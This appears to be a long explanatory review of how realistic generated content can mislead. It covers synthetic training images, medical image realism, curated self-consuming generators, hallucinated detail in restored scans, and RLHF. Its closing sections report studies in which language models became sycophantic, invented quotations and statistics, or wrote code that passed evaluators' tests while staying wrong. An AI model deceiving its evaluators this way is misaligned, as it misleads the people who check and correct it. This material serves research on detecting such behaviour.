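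| Truncation | Inception Score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 339 | 20.8 | 5.1% |
| 0.5 | 316 | 14.4 | 15.7% |
| 1.0 | 215 | 7.4 | 39.1% |
| 1.5 | 109 | 11.8 | 42.7% |
| 2.0 | 50 | 28.7 | 41.0% |
| Real photographs | 332 | 2.5 | 73.1% |

At a setting of 0.2, the generated images had a higher Inception Score than real photographs, but the classifier trained on them was right only 5 percent of the time. Across the eight settings, the correlation between Inception Score and top-1 accuracy was −0.86, so a developer who tuned for a higher score would have made the training data worse.

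Ravuri and Vinyals also found almost no correlation between FID and accuracy, with a magnitude of only 0.16. This slightly understates how well FID tracks accuracy, because the result depends on the 2.0 setting. Without that setting, the correlation calculated from their figures is about −0.88, which is strong and in the right direction, since lower FID is better. FID did reflect the lack of variety at low settings, but the score was worse at 2.0 than at 0.2, even though the images at 2.0 trained a classifier eight times as accurate.

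Cleaner images did better when they supplemented the real photographs than when they replaced them. Some of the lowest truncation settings raised top-5 accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points, perhaps because the real photographs already supplied the variety.

### Better-looking generators, worse training data

Generators have improved enormously since 2019, so one might expect their images to be better for training as well. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, tested this with thirteen open text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025. They gave each model only the name of a category and had it make 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet categories. They trained a classifier on each set and tested it twice, on real photographs and on fresh images from the same generator. These are some of the results:

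| Source of training images | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on the generator's own images |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 73.0% | |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion XL (2023) | 30.5% | 83.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 (2024) | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Flux-dev (2024) | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Lumina 2.0 (2025) | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 9.9% | 97.9% |

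The decline is uneven but large. The classifier trained on Qwen-Image's pictures recognised nearly all of that model's other pictures but only a tenth of the real photographs. Stable Diffusion 1.5 also ranked highest and Qwen-Image lowest when the researchers trained programs to locate objects instead of naming them.

One reason is lack of variety. Newer models often put the object in the centre of the picture, in front of a blurred or plain background. Real photographs also show it half hidden, off to one side or among clutter. In the study, classifiers were generally better when trained on sets with higher *coverage*, the share of real photographs that have at least one generated image with similar features.

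Synthetic images also fall short in fine texture. Classifiers trained on them and given only patches of 9 by 9 pixels fell further behind their counterparts trained on real photographs than classifiers given only the shapes in a scene did. Some of this loss comes from the compression step in these generators. When Adamkiewicz and colleagues compressed and restored real photographs in the same way, accuracy fell from 73 to about 70 percent, but for classifiers given only the fine detail, it fell from 52 to about 37 percent.

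Much of the decline comes from the short prompts. When the researchers replaced the category names with two- or three-sentence descriptions of real photographs, the newer models made more varied images and trained better classifiers, although their textures hardly improved. I therefore read the table as a warning about new generators' default output rather than a limit on what they can produce. But the descriptions came from the real training photographs, which a developer who needs synthetic data may not have. A language model could invent varied descriptions instead, but the study did not test this.

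It also left out proprietary generators and anything from 2026. *GenSyn10* (2026) partly updates it, using three leading open models from late 2025 to imitate CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. The generated images covered only about 26 percent of the range of the real ones.

### Medical images that pass for real

Hospitals can't freely share patients' scans, so synthetic ones are attractive for training medical software. Because these images don't depict any particular patient, an invented detail can't be wrong about a real person, as it can in a restored scan.

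In *Expert Validation of Synthetic Cervical Spine Radiographs*, Barr, Karmur and colleagues (2025) trained a generator on 4,963 neck X-rays. Eight specialists, all co-authors, each looked at 50 groups of four images and tried to pick the one real X-ray. They succeeded 29.0 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. They also rated the real and synthetic images about equally realistic.

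However, the researchers had removed images with impossible anatomy, such as a windpipe behind the spine, before the specialists saw any. The same screening cut the larger collection they published from 27,000 images to 20,063, so about one in four was visibly wrong. They left it to later work to determine whether the images are useful for training.

Two 2025 studies of RoentGen, a chest X-ray generator, show that the outcome of a visual Turing test also depends on how researchers run it. In *Eyes Tell the Truth*, Wong, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 16 radiologists classify 30 real and 30 synthetic X-rays. Individually, they recognised 86 percent of the real images and 74 percent of the synthetic ones. When the researchers combined the radiologists' votes, the group was right about 58 of the 60. In *Perceptual Evaluation of GANs and Diffusion Models for Generating X-rays*, Schuit, Parra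 and Besa (2025) showed pairs of lower-resolution X-rays to three radiologists, two of them still in training, and asked them to pick the synthetic one. Each pair held one real image and one from either RoentGen or an older type of generator. The radiologists declined to choose in about 42 percent of cases and were right in 50.4 percent of the others.

For training, it matters more that synthetic images show the disease on the label than that they look real. Wong and colleagues asked the radiologists to diagnose the X-rays before telling them that any were synthetic. The diagnoses matched the original medical reports for 55 percent of the real images and 59 percent of the synthetic ones, so the synthetic images showed disease about as well as the real ones, even though a group of radiologists could spot them as fake.

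Schuit and colleagues found the opposite problem with lung opacity, a hazy area that can be a sign of pneumonia. Their radiologists saw it in only 42 percent of the real X-rays with that label, probably because the resolution was poor. But they saw it in just 27 percent of the RoentGen images meant to show it, and in 7 percent of the other generator's. A classifier trained on such images could learn to label clear lungs as diseased.

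In *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?*, Peng, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested Nano Banana, a general-purpose image generator. A clinician told its chest X-rays from real ones with 76 percent accuracy. For each of three conditions, the researchers generated 300 images, half of them healthy, and trained a classifier on 220 of them. They tested it on real images and compared it with a model trained on real images. The results below are AUROCs, the chance that a model gives a random patient with the condition a higher risk score than a random patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

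| Condition and test set | Trained on synthetic images | Trained on real images |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, Chest X-Ray dataset | 0.792 | 0.845 |
| Pneumonia, RSNA dataset | 0.877 | 0.908 |
| Kidney stones | 0.711 | 0.749 |
| Retinal detachment, public dataset | 0.963 | 0.937 |
| Retinal detachment, private dataset | 0.663 | 0.628 |

This is a good result for images that a clinician could usually recognise as fake. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in the first four rows, but they did not design the study to prove equivalence. The kidney-stone result, for example, has a 95 percent interval from 0.60 to 0.82. Nano Banana may also have seen the public test images during training. The drop on the private eye photographs is consistent with this, but the comparison model's score dropped just as much, so those photographs may be harder.

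Some visible flaws did affect performance. The raw chest X-rays had watermarks and showed too much of the body below the chest. Cropping out the bottom 30 percent raised the AUROC on the first pneumonia dataset from 0.643 to 0.792.

A model can rank patients well and still give misleading probabilities. Its probabilities are well *calibrated* if, for example, about 30 percent of the patients it gives a 30 percent risk have the disease. This differs from calibrating a simulation, which means adjusting it to fit data. The classifiers trained on synthetic images were better calibrated than those trained on real ones for kidney stones and in one pneumonia test. In the other tests they were generally worse calibrated and tended to overestimate the risk, which could lead doctors to treat patients unnecessarily.

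The study also includes plausible images that lack the intended content. An ultrasound expert rated Nano Banana's pictures of neck arteries 4.00 out of 5 for plausibility on average. The expert then looked at 50 pairs that were supposed to show a person with a lower and a higher body mass index, and told the two images apart correctly in 18 pairs, got 16 wrong, and couldn't tell in the other 16.

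So synthetic images can be useful for training without fooling a clinician, and realistic ones can lack the feature they are supposed to teach. The synthetic neck X-rays may still be good training data, but the fact that they fooled specialists is weak evidence for that.

### Training on people's favourite images

Image generators can also learn from generated images. Midjourney, a commercial generator, gives users four pictures for each request, and they choose which to enlarge. JourneyDB, a public dataset, contains pictures chosen this way, so later models can be trained on them.

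Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens if each model trains only on people's picks from the previous model's output. They give every image x a score r(x) for how much people like it. Someone who sees K images picks image x_k with probability

e^r(x_k) / (e^r(x_1) + … + e^r(x_K))

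The average score then rises in every round until the scores no longer vary, and the model produces only images with the highest score. This happens even when the preference is slight. Suppose a model makes two kinds of image equally often, and people shown one of each choose the first kind 52.5 percent of the time. If they pick from a large number of images in each round, the first kind will make up 73 percent of the output after 10 rounds and more than 99 percent after 50. In this case, repeated picking is mathematically equivalent to RLHF with an ever weaker penalty for departing from the original model.

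Ferbach and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, using a classifier's confidence as a stand-in for people's taste. The confidence score was not designed to favour any category, but the mix of categories became steadily more unequal. When real photographs made up two-thirds of the training data, the mix stayed roughly even and the average confidence score still rose.

Real data limits the drift but doesn't remove it, since the model still moves towards what people like. The researchers' proof that the model stays near the real data applies only if the images users pick make up less than 1/K of the training set, where K is the number of images they choose from. With four images to choose from, the limit is a quarter. The loop may remain stable with a larger share. Another remedy is to keep all the old data and add to it. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites earlier work showing that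 this can stop errors from growing without limit.

People's tastes may also change as they get used to generated images. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) added this effect to the mathematics in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. In their model, almost any kind of image can take over without real data if it starts with a large enough lead, because people come to like what they keep seeing. With enough real data in every round, the model and its users settle into the same state regardless of where they started.

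Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) argue in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* that variety can survive without real data if people with different tastes take turns picking. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, each taste was a preference for one category. With one taste, almost all the output ended up in a single category, while with five it was about as varied as an even mix of five or six.

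That is much better than collapse, but still only about half of the original ten. The theory likewise predicts that images outside everyone's favourites will disappear, yet a classifier needs those dull and awkward images in its training set. When one of two tastes decided only 30 percent of the picks, almost all the output again fell into one category.

Selecting for realism can sometimes help. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Self-Consuming Diffusion Models with Latent Space Filtering*, reduced the deterioration by removing the less realistic synthetic images from mixed training sets, without paying people to label anything. Their filter detects signs of degradation that build up over generations, rather than choosing the most attractive images. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) lists other methods, which correct the images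 with expert rules before reuse or check them with a separate model.

How well this selection works in practice is still uncertain. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) notes that nobody has thoroughly evaluated curation and filtering as remedies. The CIFAR-10 experiments used small images and simulated human preferences with a program. The narrow output of recent generators resembles what the theory predicts, but Adamkiewicz and colleagues did not test whether training on people's favourite images caused it.

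## Restored images with invented detail

Unlike a synthetic X-ray, a restored image has an original that it should match. *Image restoration* means recovering a picture from damaged or incomplete data, for example by sharpening a blurred photograph, filling in a missing part, or reconstructing a medical scan from fewer measurements than usual. A blood vessel in a restored scan is an error if the patient doesn't have it, however realistic it looks.

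Restoring an image is difficult because many originals can produce the same damaged picture. Suppose a program shrinks a black-and-white image by replacing each block of 4 by 4 pixels with its average shade. If a block's average is exactly mid-grey, it had eight black pixels and eight white ones, which can be arranged in 12,870 ways. A program that enlarges the image again has to choose one arrangement, using what it learned about real images in training. It can avoid arrangements that real images rarely contain, but it can't determine from the grey value which of the others is right.

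*Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) distinguishes visibly implausible artifacts from plausible details that the measurements don't support. A developer who tunes a restoration program by eye can remove the artifacts but can't detect the unsupported details.

### Accuracy against realism

Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that beyond a certain point, restored images can look more real only by becoming less accurate. In their setup, an original image X is damaged to give Y, then restored to give X̂. *Distortion* is the average difference between restored images and their originals, E[Δ(X, X̂)], where Δ might be the squared error. *Perceptual quality* is how closely restored images as a group resemble real ones, regardless of whether each one matches its own original. They measure it as d(p_X, p_X̂),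 a distance between the two distributions that is zero if they match.

One such distance, total variation (d), corresponds to a visual Turing test in which an observer sees either a real or a restored image, with equal chance, and has to say which it is. The best possible observer is right with probability ½ + ½d, which is no better than tossing a coin when d is zero.

The theorem concerns the best perceptual quality that any method can reach without exceeding an average distortion of D:

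P(D) = min d(p_X, p_X̂), subject to E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D

P(D) can't rise as D grows, because allowing more distortion only adds methods to choose from. For most common distances, P(D) is also convex, so when a method is already very accurate, making it slightly more accurate requires a large loss of realism, and when it is already very realistic, making it slightly more realistic requires a large loss of accuracy. The proof of convexity combines two methods by choosing between them at random for each image. The combined method's distortion is the average of theirs, and its distance from real images is no greater than the average of theirs.

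This would not amount to a trade-off if the most accurate method also produced perfectly realistic images, but it generally doesn't. An invented example with a single pixel shows why. The pixel is white (+1) or black (−1) with equal chance, and the sensor reads it correctly 80 percent of the time. After a reading of +1, the estimate with the smallest squared error is the average of the two possibilities, weighted by their probabilities:

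0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6

Its mean squared error is 0.8 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 1.6² = 0.64. But no real pixel has a value of 0.6, so anyone can tell that it isn't an original. Other methods look real and have larger errors:

| Method | Mean squared error | Pixels that are wrong but look real | Best observer's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average (±0.6) | 0.64 | 0% | 100% |
| Repeat the reading | 0.80 | 20% | 50% |
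| Draw at random with 80/20 odds | 1.28 | 32% | 50% |
| Ignore the reading and toss a coin | 2.00 | 50% | 50% |

Repeating the reading is the most accurate of the realistic methods, but it gets one pixel in five wrong, and the errors aren't visible. The grey pixels have a smaller average error, and their shade also shows how uncertain the value is. If the sensor were right 99 percent of the time, the estimate after a reading of +1 would be 0.98, which is almost pure white.

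A program could also use grey for half of the pixels and repeat the reading for the rest. The error would then be 0.72, and the best observer would be right 75 percent of the time. For this pixel, P(D) falls in a straight line from 1 at an error of 0.64 to 0 at an error of 0.80.

Blau and Michaeli also proved that, with squared error, perfect perceptual quality never requires more than twice the minimum error. A method can always achieve perfect quality at twice the minimum by drawing at random from the originals that could have produced the damaged image, according to their probabilities. The original and the restored image are then two independent draws from the same distribution. If that distribution has variance v, the average squared difference between two draws is 2v, while the weighted average has an error of v. For the pixel, this gives 1.28, twice 0.64. Some methods have less error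 than this, and repeating the reading raises the error only 25 percent above the minimum.

Choosing the most probable original doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose only one pixel in ten is white. When a pixel reads as white, there is still a 69 percent chance that it is black, so the program always chooses black. It is right 90 percent of the time, but every white pixel disappears. Blau and Michaeli saw a similar effect in noisy images of handwritten digits mixed with blank squares. As they added noise, this method returned more and more blanks. In a medical scan, the equivalent would be replacing a rare abnormality with normal tissue.

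Developers can choose how much accuracy to give up. In a common approach, a second program learns to tell restored images from real ones, and the restoration program learns to reduce the sum

distortion + λ × (how easily the second program can tell)

The second program scores the results, and a larger λ gives that score more weight. When Blau and Michaeli raised λ on the digits, the results went from blurry and accurate to sharp and inaccurate.

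### The cost in uncertainty

Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, measured the cost of realism by how unpredictable the error becomes. Their measure is the *entropy power* of the error X̂ − X, given the damaged image. For an error E made up of n numbers, such as one per pixel, it is

N(E) = e^(2h(E)/n) / (2πe)

where h is the entropy, which is higher when the error is spread over more possible values. For a single number with a normal distribution, entropy power equals the variance. The *inherent uncertainty* of a restoration problem is the entropy power of the original itself, given the damaged image.

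Suppose a brightness value follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the sensor adds noise that also has variance 1. Given a reading of y, the original value has a mean of y/2 and an inherent uncertainty, measured as variance, of 0.5. A program that returns y/2 adds no further error, but its output lacks the variation found among originals with the same reading. To imitate that variation, the program has to add random noise with a variance of 0.5, which doubles the variance of the error to 1.0.

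Cohen and colleagues proved that restoring an image with perfect perceptual quality always requires at least twice the inherent uncertainty. At perfect quality, the restored image and the original must be independent draws from the same distribution, given the damaged image. By a standard inequality, the entropy power of the difference between two independent quantities is at least the sum of their separate entropy powers.

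This result uses a stricter standard of realism than Blau and Michaeli's. Restored images must match real ones even for an observer who can also see the damaged input. Repeating the pixel's reading would fail this standard because the restored pixel would always agree with the reading, while a real one disagrees a fifth of the time. An observer who saw both the pixel and the reading could correctly judge whether the pixel was real or restored 60 percent of the time.

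Entropy power, unlike squared error, also ignores constant mistakes. If a program makes every pixel brighter by the same amount, its squared error can grow greatly while its entropy power stays the same. By this definition, even a program that returns the same blank square for every input has the minimum uncertainty, since it adds no randomness. Low uncertainty therefore doesn't mean that a restored image is accurate. However, Cohen and colleagues proved that an unbiased method's squared error per pixel can't be lower than its entropy power.

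They also compared 16 methods of enlarging photographs fourfold and found none that combined low uncertainty with high perceptual quality. Entropy is very hard to estimate for whole images, so they used an upper bound calculated from the covariance of the errors. This bound is closer to squared error than the quantity in the theorem is. A second comparison, on filling in missing parts of pictures, is weaker evidence because it covered 11 settings of one type of generator, and their uncertainty differed by only about 3 percent.

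### When both can improve

The trade-off between accuracy and realism has a proof, unlike the one between sounding human and keeping the meaning in simulated replies, but the proof applies only at the limit of what is possible. A poor method can improve in both. Blau and Michaeli compared 16 programs for enlarging photographs and found that accuracy and visual quality could rise together among programs far from the limit, but near it, the more accurate programs tended to produce worse-looking images.

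Medical scans can also improve in both respects. Asari, Yasaka and colleagues (2025) reconstructed contrast-enhanced brain MRI scans of 47 patients with a standard deep-learning program and with one that also increases the resolution. They reported that the second program improved both image quality and the detection of metastases. This doesn't conflict with the theorem, since the standard program may have been well short of the limit. Detection of metastases is also a different measure of correctness from average error.

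The accuracy lost to realism depends on how much information the damage destroyed. With a sensor that is right 99 percent of the time, the smallest possible error for the pixel is 0.0396, and using the reading unchanged gives 0.0400. The theorem assumes an observer who notices every difference. Real people miss many, so an image may fool them with a smaller loss of accuracy. Researchers still don't know which mathematical distance best matches human perception.

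The same reasoning applies to compressed images, where a smaller file holds less information about the original. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes how researchers have added the amount of data to the trade-off as a third quantity.

### Invented anatomy in medical scans

An MRI scanner collects data line by line, so collecting fewer lines makes the scan faster. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition to reconstruct brain scans from such incomplete data. The organisers gave competitors about a quarter or an eighth of the lines from full scans. They then compared the reconstructions with the full scans using *SSIM*, a score for structural similarity that equals 1 when two images are identical. Six radiologists judged the top three entries in each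 track, with the full scans for reference.

One program added a false blood vessel to a scan, possibly because surgical staples had distorted the data. Another added a bright line that looked like a fluid-filled cleft, and a third added what looked like a groove in the brain's surface or a prominent vessel. Some programs instead made an abnormality look like normal anatomy. All of these images had high SSIM scores.

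The averages were not much more informative about whether a scan was good enough. The winning team scored 0.964 with a quarter of the data and 0.952 with an eighth, yet several radiologists said none of the images made from an eighth would be acceptable. SSIM was more useful for ranking the finalists. In 16 of 18 cases, the radiologists gave their best rating to the image with the highest score.

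SSIM also rewarded matching the random noise in the air around the head, which has no medical value. One team set this background to nearly zero and lost about 0.3 points. In the previous year's competition, another team had built a separate model to put the noise back.

The finalists had trained their programs on SSIM or similar measures of accuracy, not on realism, so the competition does not directly test the theorem. The blurring that radiologists saw, especially with an eighth of the data, is what one would expect from such training. But the programs still invented details, so training for accuracy isn't enough to prevent this. Training for realism can also cause invented details. *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024) cites 2018 work, led by a different Cohen, on programs that convert one type of medical image into another. Training these programs to match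 the overall distribution of real images could make them add false features.

*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) quotes more recent evidence from a clinical study of Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial reconstruction program. With faster scans, image quality was good or fair in 94.5 percent of cases, and it was at least as good as the standard in 95.7 percent of sequences (each sequence is one series of images within an examination). Yet 84.8 percent of the faster sequences had new artifacts. These may not all have looked like real anatomy, but in two patients new spots in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease.

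### Finding invented detail

Scores for a whole image can miss a small invention because the rest of the image is accurate. In *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026), Kc, Zeng and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration therefore compare small patches. In one test, they enlarged low-resolution CT scans with a program trained partly to fool a second program, as in the formula with λ. One result showed two loops of bowel where the patient had a single continuous one. It looked like normal anatomy, and the error was clear only when the image was compared with the original.

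Their method works as follows:

1. It cuts the restored image and a reference image into matching patches, here 64 by 64 pixels.
2. It separates each patch into coarse shapes and progressively finer detail, and measures how well the two patches agree at each level.
3. It finds the level of detail at which agreement drops below a chosen value, 0.5 for the CT scans.
4. It flags the patch if this happens at too coarse a level. The researchers set the cut-off using patches where they had already identified invented detail.

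The method flagged 3.7 percent of patches in smooth-looking CT images and 6.5 percent in sharper ones. Kc and colleagues attribute the difference to the restoration program's training, which used only smooth images. But a second program, which they say was trained on sharp images, had a similar gap, with 4.2 percent flagged in smooth images and 7.5 percent in sharp ones. Sharp images may be harder to restore or easier to flag.

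These are rates of suspected, not confirmed, errors, and the method also missed some invented details that it caught in neighbouring slices. The researchers set the cut-off on five images from the same patient they used for the main test, so testing on other patients would be a more independent check. The method also needs a full-quality reference, which a hospital won't have if it uses the program to avoid a full scan, so it is mainly useful for testing programs before hospitals adopt them. *HalluGen* (2025) presents a generator that adds realistic false details so that researchers can check whether their detectors find them.

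Iagaru and colleagues calculate how large an invented detail could be, without needing the true image. They consider all the realistic originals that could have produced a given measurement, allowing for noise, and find the two that differ most. No method can have a worst-case error smaller than half the distance between these two. For the pixel, the two originals are +1 and −1, so the limit is 1. A mid-grey value of 0 is off by 1 in either case, while a realistic value is off by 2 if it is wrong.

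Researchers proved that if a program's outputs are realistic and fit the measurements, it can't invent a detail larger than the full distance. But if such a program also gives nearly the same answer each time, it will certainly invent details smaller than half that distance for some originals. This holds for any design, including the latest generators.

In one experiment, researchers shrank images of handwritten digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 12 by 12 and trained the same type of program to restore them with different amounts of noise. Without noise, the program invented no details in 100 test images, even though they included digits it had never seen in training, but it invented more as the noise increased. It restored one 4 as a convincing 9, and the error persisted when the researchers repeated the restoration with 50 different patterns of noise. Repeated results are therefore weak evidence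 that a detail is real.

The limits are harder to apply to real scans, because researchers have only a sample of all realistic originals. The two most different images in the sample may be more alike than the two most different originals overall, so the estimate can be too low. In the fastMRI collection, the researchers rarely found real scans that fitted the same measurement.

They therefore suggest a test for individual details. A radiologist who wonders whether a cyst is real can paste healthy tissue over it. Software then removes any part of the change that the scanner would have detected. If the cyst is gone and the altered scan still looks realistic, the measurements can't show whether the cyst is there. If the cyst is still visible, the measurements support it. The test requires an exact description of how the scanner turns a body into data. That process must also be linear, meaning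 that the data from the sum of two images equal the sum of the data from each image.

If the data fit an image both with and without a detail, better software can't determine whether the detail is real, but another measurement may. In the Deep Resolve Boost study, other sequences from the same examinations, including high-resolution 3D images, confirmed that the two patients with suspicious spots had no lesions there.

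## Does training on human preferences make wrong answers more convincing?

People who rate chatbots' answers often lack the time or knowledge to check them, much as a radiologist who sees only a restored scan may be unable to tell an invented blood vessel from a real one. RLHF uses the raters' ratings to adjust the model. If raters tend to approve of a certain kind of wrong answer, the training could make such answers more common, or make each one harder to recognise.

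### What raters reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for such tendencies in data that Anthropic used to train its assistants. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 pairs, each with a recorded human preference, on 23 features such as truthfulness, politeness and concision. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature raised an answer's chance of being preferred when the other features were equal. No feature moved that chance more than about 6 percentage points from 50 percent. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest features, but truthfulness also helped.

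"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether people and reward models prefer truthful answers to ones that agree with a user's mistake. For each of 266 misconceptions, such as that the sun looks yellow from space, the researchers prepared a sycophantic answer arguing for the misconception and a truthful one explaining the mistake. Crowd workers, who weren't allowed to look anything up, usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred the sycophantic answer 45 percent of the time for the hardest ones. When the truthful answer disagreed without explaining why, the reward model preferred the sycophantic one 95 percent of the time. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers picked each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts.

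Selecting answers with a flawed reward model can still make them less sycophantic than not selecting at all. When Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became less common. During Claude 2's training, two kinds increased, though the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. In another test, a model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 answers to each misconception, and the reward model selected one. For the hardest misconceptions, the selected answer was sycophantic about 75 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent for an ideal reward model that always ranked truthful answers higher. So in about half of these cases, the reward model selected a sycophantic answer when a truthful one was available.

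Raters also respond to a confident tone. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) had one group of crowd workers score the overall quality of 900 texts and another group mark specific errors. Refusing to answer lowered the quality score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to write either assertively or cautiously, and checked a sample for errors themselves. The crowd workers missed more factual errors in assertive texts than in cautious ones. The crowd workers also thought the cautious texts contained more errors than texts in the models' normal style, but the researchers found fewer, partly because cautious texts tended to be shorter and make fewer claims.

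Assertiveness correlated with the quality score at 0.68. Better answers may also sound more confident, so this doesn't prove that a confident tone causes high scores. But a reward model trained on such scores would learn to favour the tone either way.

In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), evaluators judged answers from several chatbots over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted wrong but well-formed answers as credible. The researchers changed both the tasks and the scoring forms between rounds, so it's hard to tell how much of this came from fluency rather than fatigue or the new forms. Length can also mislead judges. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which a model trained on Stack Exchange users' votes learned to write longer answers of lower quality.

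### Three rewards

These studies show that raters have weaknesses, but not that training exploits them. To test that, Wen and colleagues measured correctness and human approval before and after training a model on a third quantity, the training score. They defined the three as follows:

| | Questions about a passage | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The model chose the answer that people without a time limit had agreed on | The program passed every test for the problem, 34 on average |
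| Human approval | After up to 3 minutes, an evaluator was more than 50% confident that the answer was right | After up to 10 minutes, an evaluator was more than 50% confident that the program was right |
| Training score | A reward model's rating of the answer and the argument for it | Whether the program passed the two simplest tests |

The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset with passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on people's judgments of arguments about QuALITY questions, and the general one on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts.

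The programming problems came from APPS, a collection of difficult exercises. There were too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues based the training score on the evaluators' habits instead. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the score used two. It correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between evaluators. Actual correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

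Both language models were small, with about 7 billion parameters. The researchers first trained them to imitate good arguments or correct programs, and kept a copy of each before RLHF for comparison. They recruited 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge answers to the questions, and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model had produced an output. Those judging programs could run their own tests.

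In each experiment, the evaluators judged outputs from both versions for 250 problems. RLHF raised human approval every time, with little or no gain in correctness:

| Training score | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
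| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators did worse than random guessing. The false positive rates include only problems that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

Approval can also rise for a harmless reason. If a model learns to explain its correct answers better, evaluators will reject fewer of them. Two simple formulas help separate this from the harmful case, with every term a share of all outputs:

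approval − correctness = wrong but accepted − right but rejected

evaluators' error rate = wrong but accepted + right but rejected

If correctness stays the same, the rise in wrong but accepted outputs is half the sum of the changes in approval and in the evaluators' error rate. For the task-specific reward model, that is (6.0 + 15.6) / 2, or about 11 percentage points. The same calculation gives about 8 points for the general reward model and 14 for the programs. These figures are approximate because correctness did change slightly, but they suggest that almost none of the extra approval went to correct outputs. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators also rejected more correct answers than before, by about 5 points.

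Depending on the experiment, between 71 and 90 percent of evaluators made more errors when judging the model's outputs after RLHF. Those judging programs spent slightly longer on the post-RLHF outputs, an average of 558 seconds compared with 540, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

Wen and colleagues also trained the models directly on correctness, using 160 of the problems for the human evaluation. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the imperfect training scores. This suggests that the cause was the imperfect score rather than reinforcement learning in general.

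### How the wrong answers persuaded people

On the reading questions, the model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but RLHF made the inventions more convincing. In one example, when asked about the effects of making academic journals free to read, the model before RLHF gave a vague argument for the wrong answer. After RLHF, it invented quotations with named economists and figures in billions of dollars, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason for agreeing. Sometimes the model after RLHF quoted real passages selectively, which was harder to catch because the quotations were genuine.

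The model's arguments also became more consistent after RLHF. Before, it sometimes started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made the mistake easier to notice. Afterward, it tended to support the same wrong answer throughout, and its errors about cause and effect were subtler.

Before RLHF, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but afterwards wrong programs could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. In one case, the program written after RLHF passed only 26.8 percent of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3 percent for the one written before, but only it passed every test the evaluator tried.

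The later programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions (small named pieces that divide up a task) and more complicated branches and loops. This led evaluators to rely more on their own tests, which the programs were now better at passing. The programs also contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as trying to read past the end of a list. Fixing such a mistake improves a program, but if the program is still wrong for another reason, the evaluator loses the best clue that something is wrong.

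Wen and colleagues adapted a method that detects faulty programs by examining a model's internal activity. It did little better than guessing on wrong programs from the RLHF model, although the method had almost perfectly identified faulty programs from a model deliberately trained to write them.

### A reward model that never saw the story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report a serious weakness in the reading experiments, which they found when they tried to build on them. Using the original code, they reproduced the main pattern for the general reward model, in which the training score rose while accuracy fell slightly. But the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98 percent of its answers. Even the published version of the model from before RLHF chose B 88.5 percent of the time.

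This happened because neither model received the full passage. During RLHF, the code cut each passage to roughly its first 480 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to determine the correct answer, and in 86 to 88 percent of cases it answered that they didn't. The reward model received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, without any of the passage.

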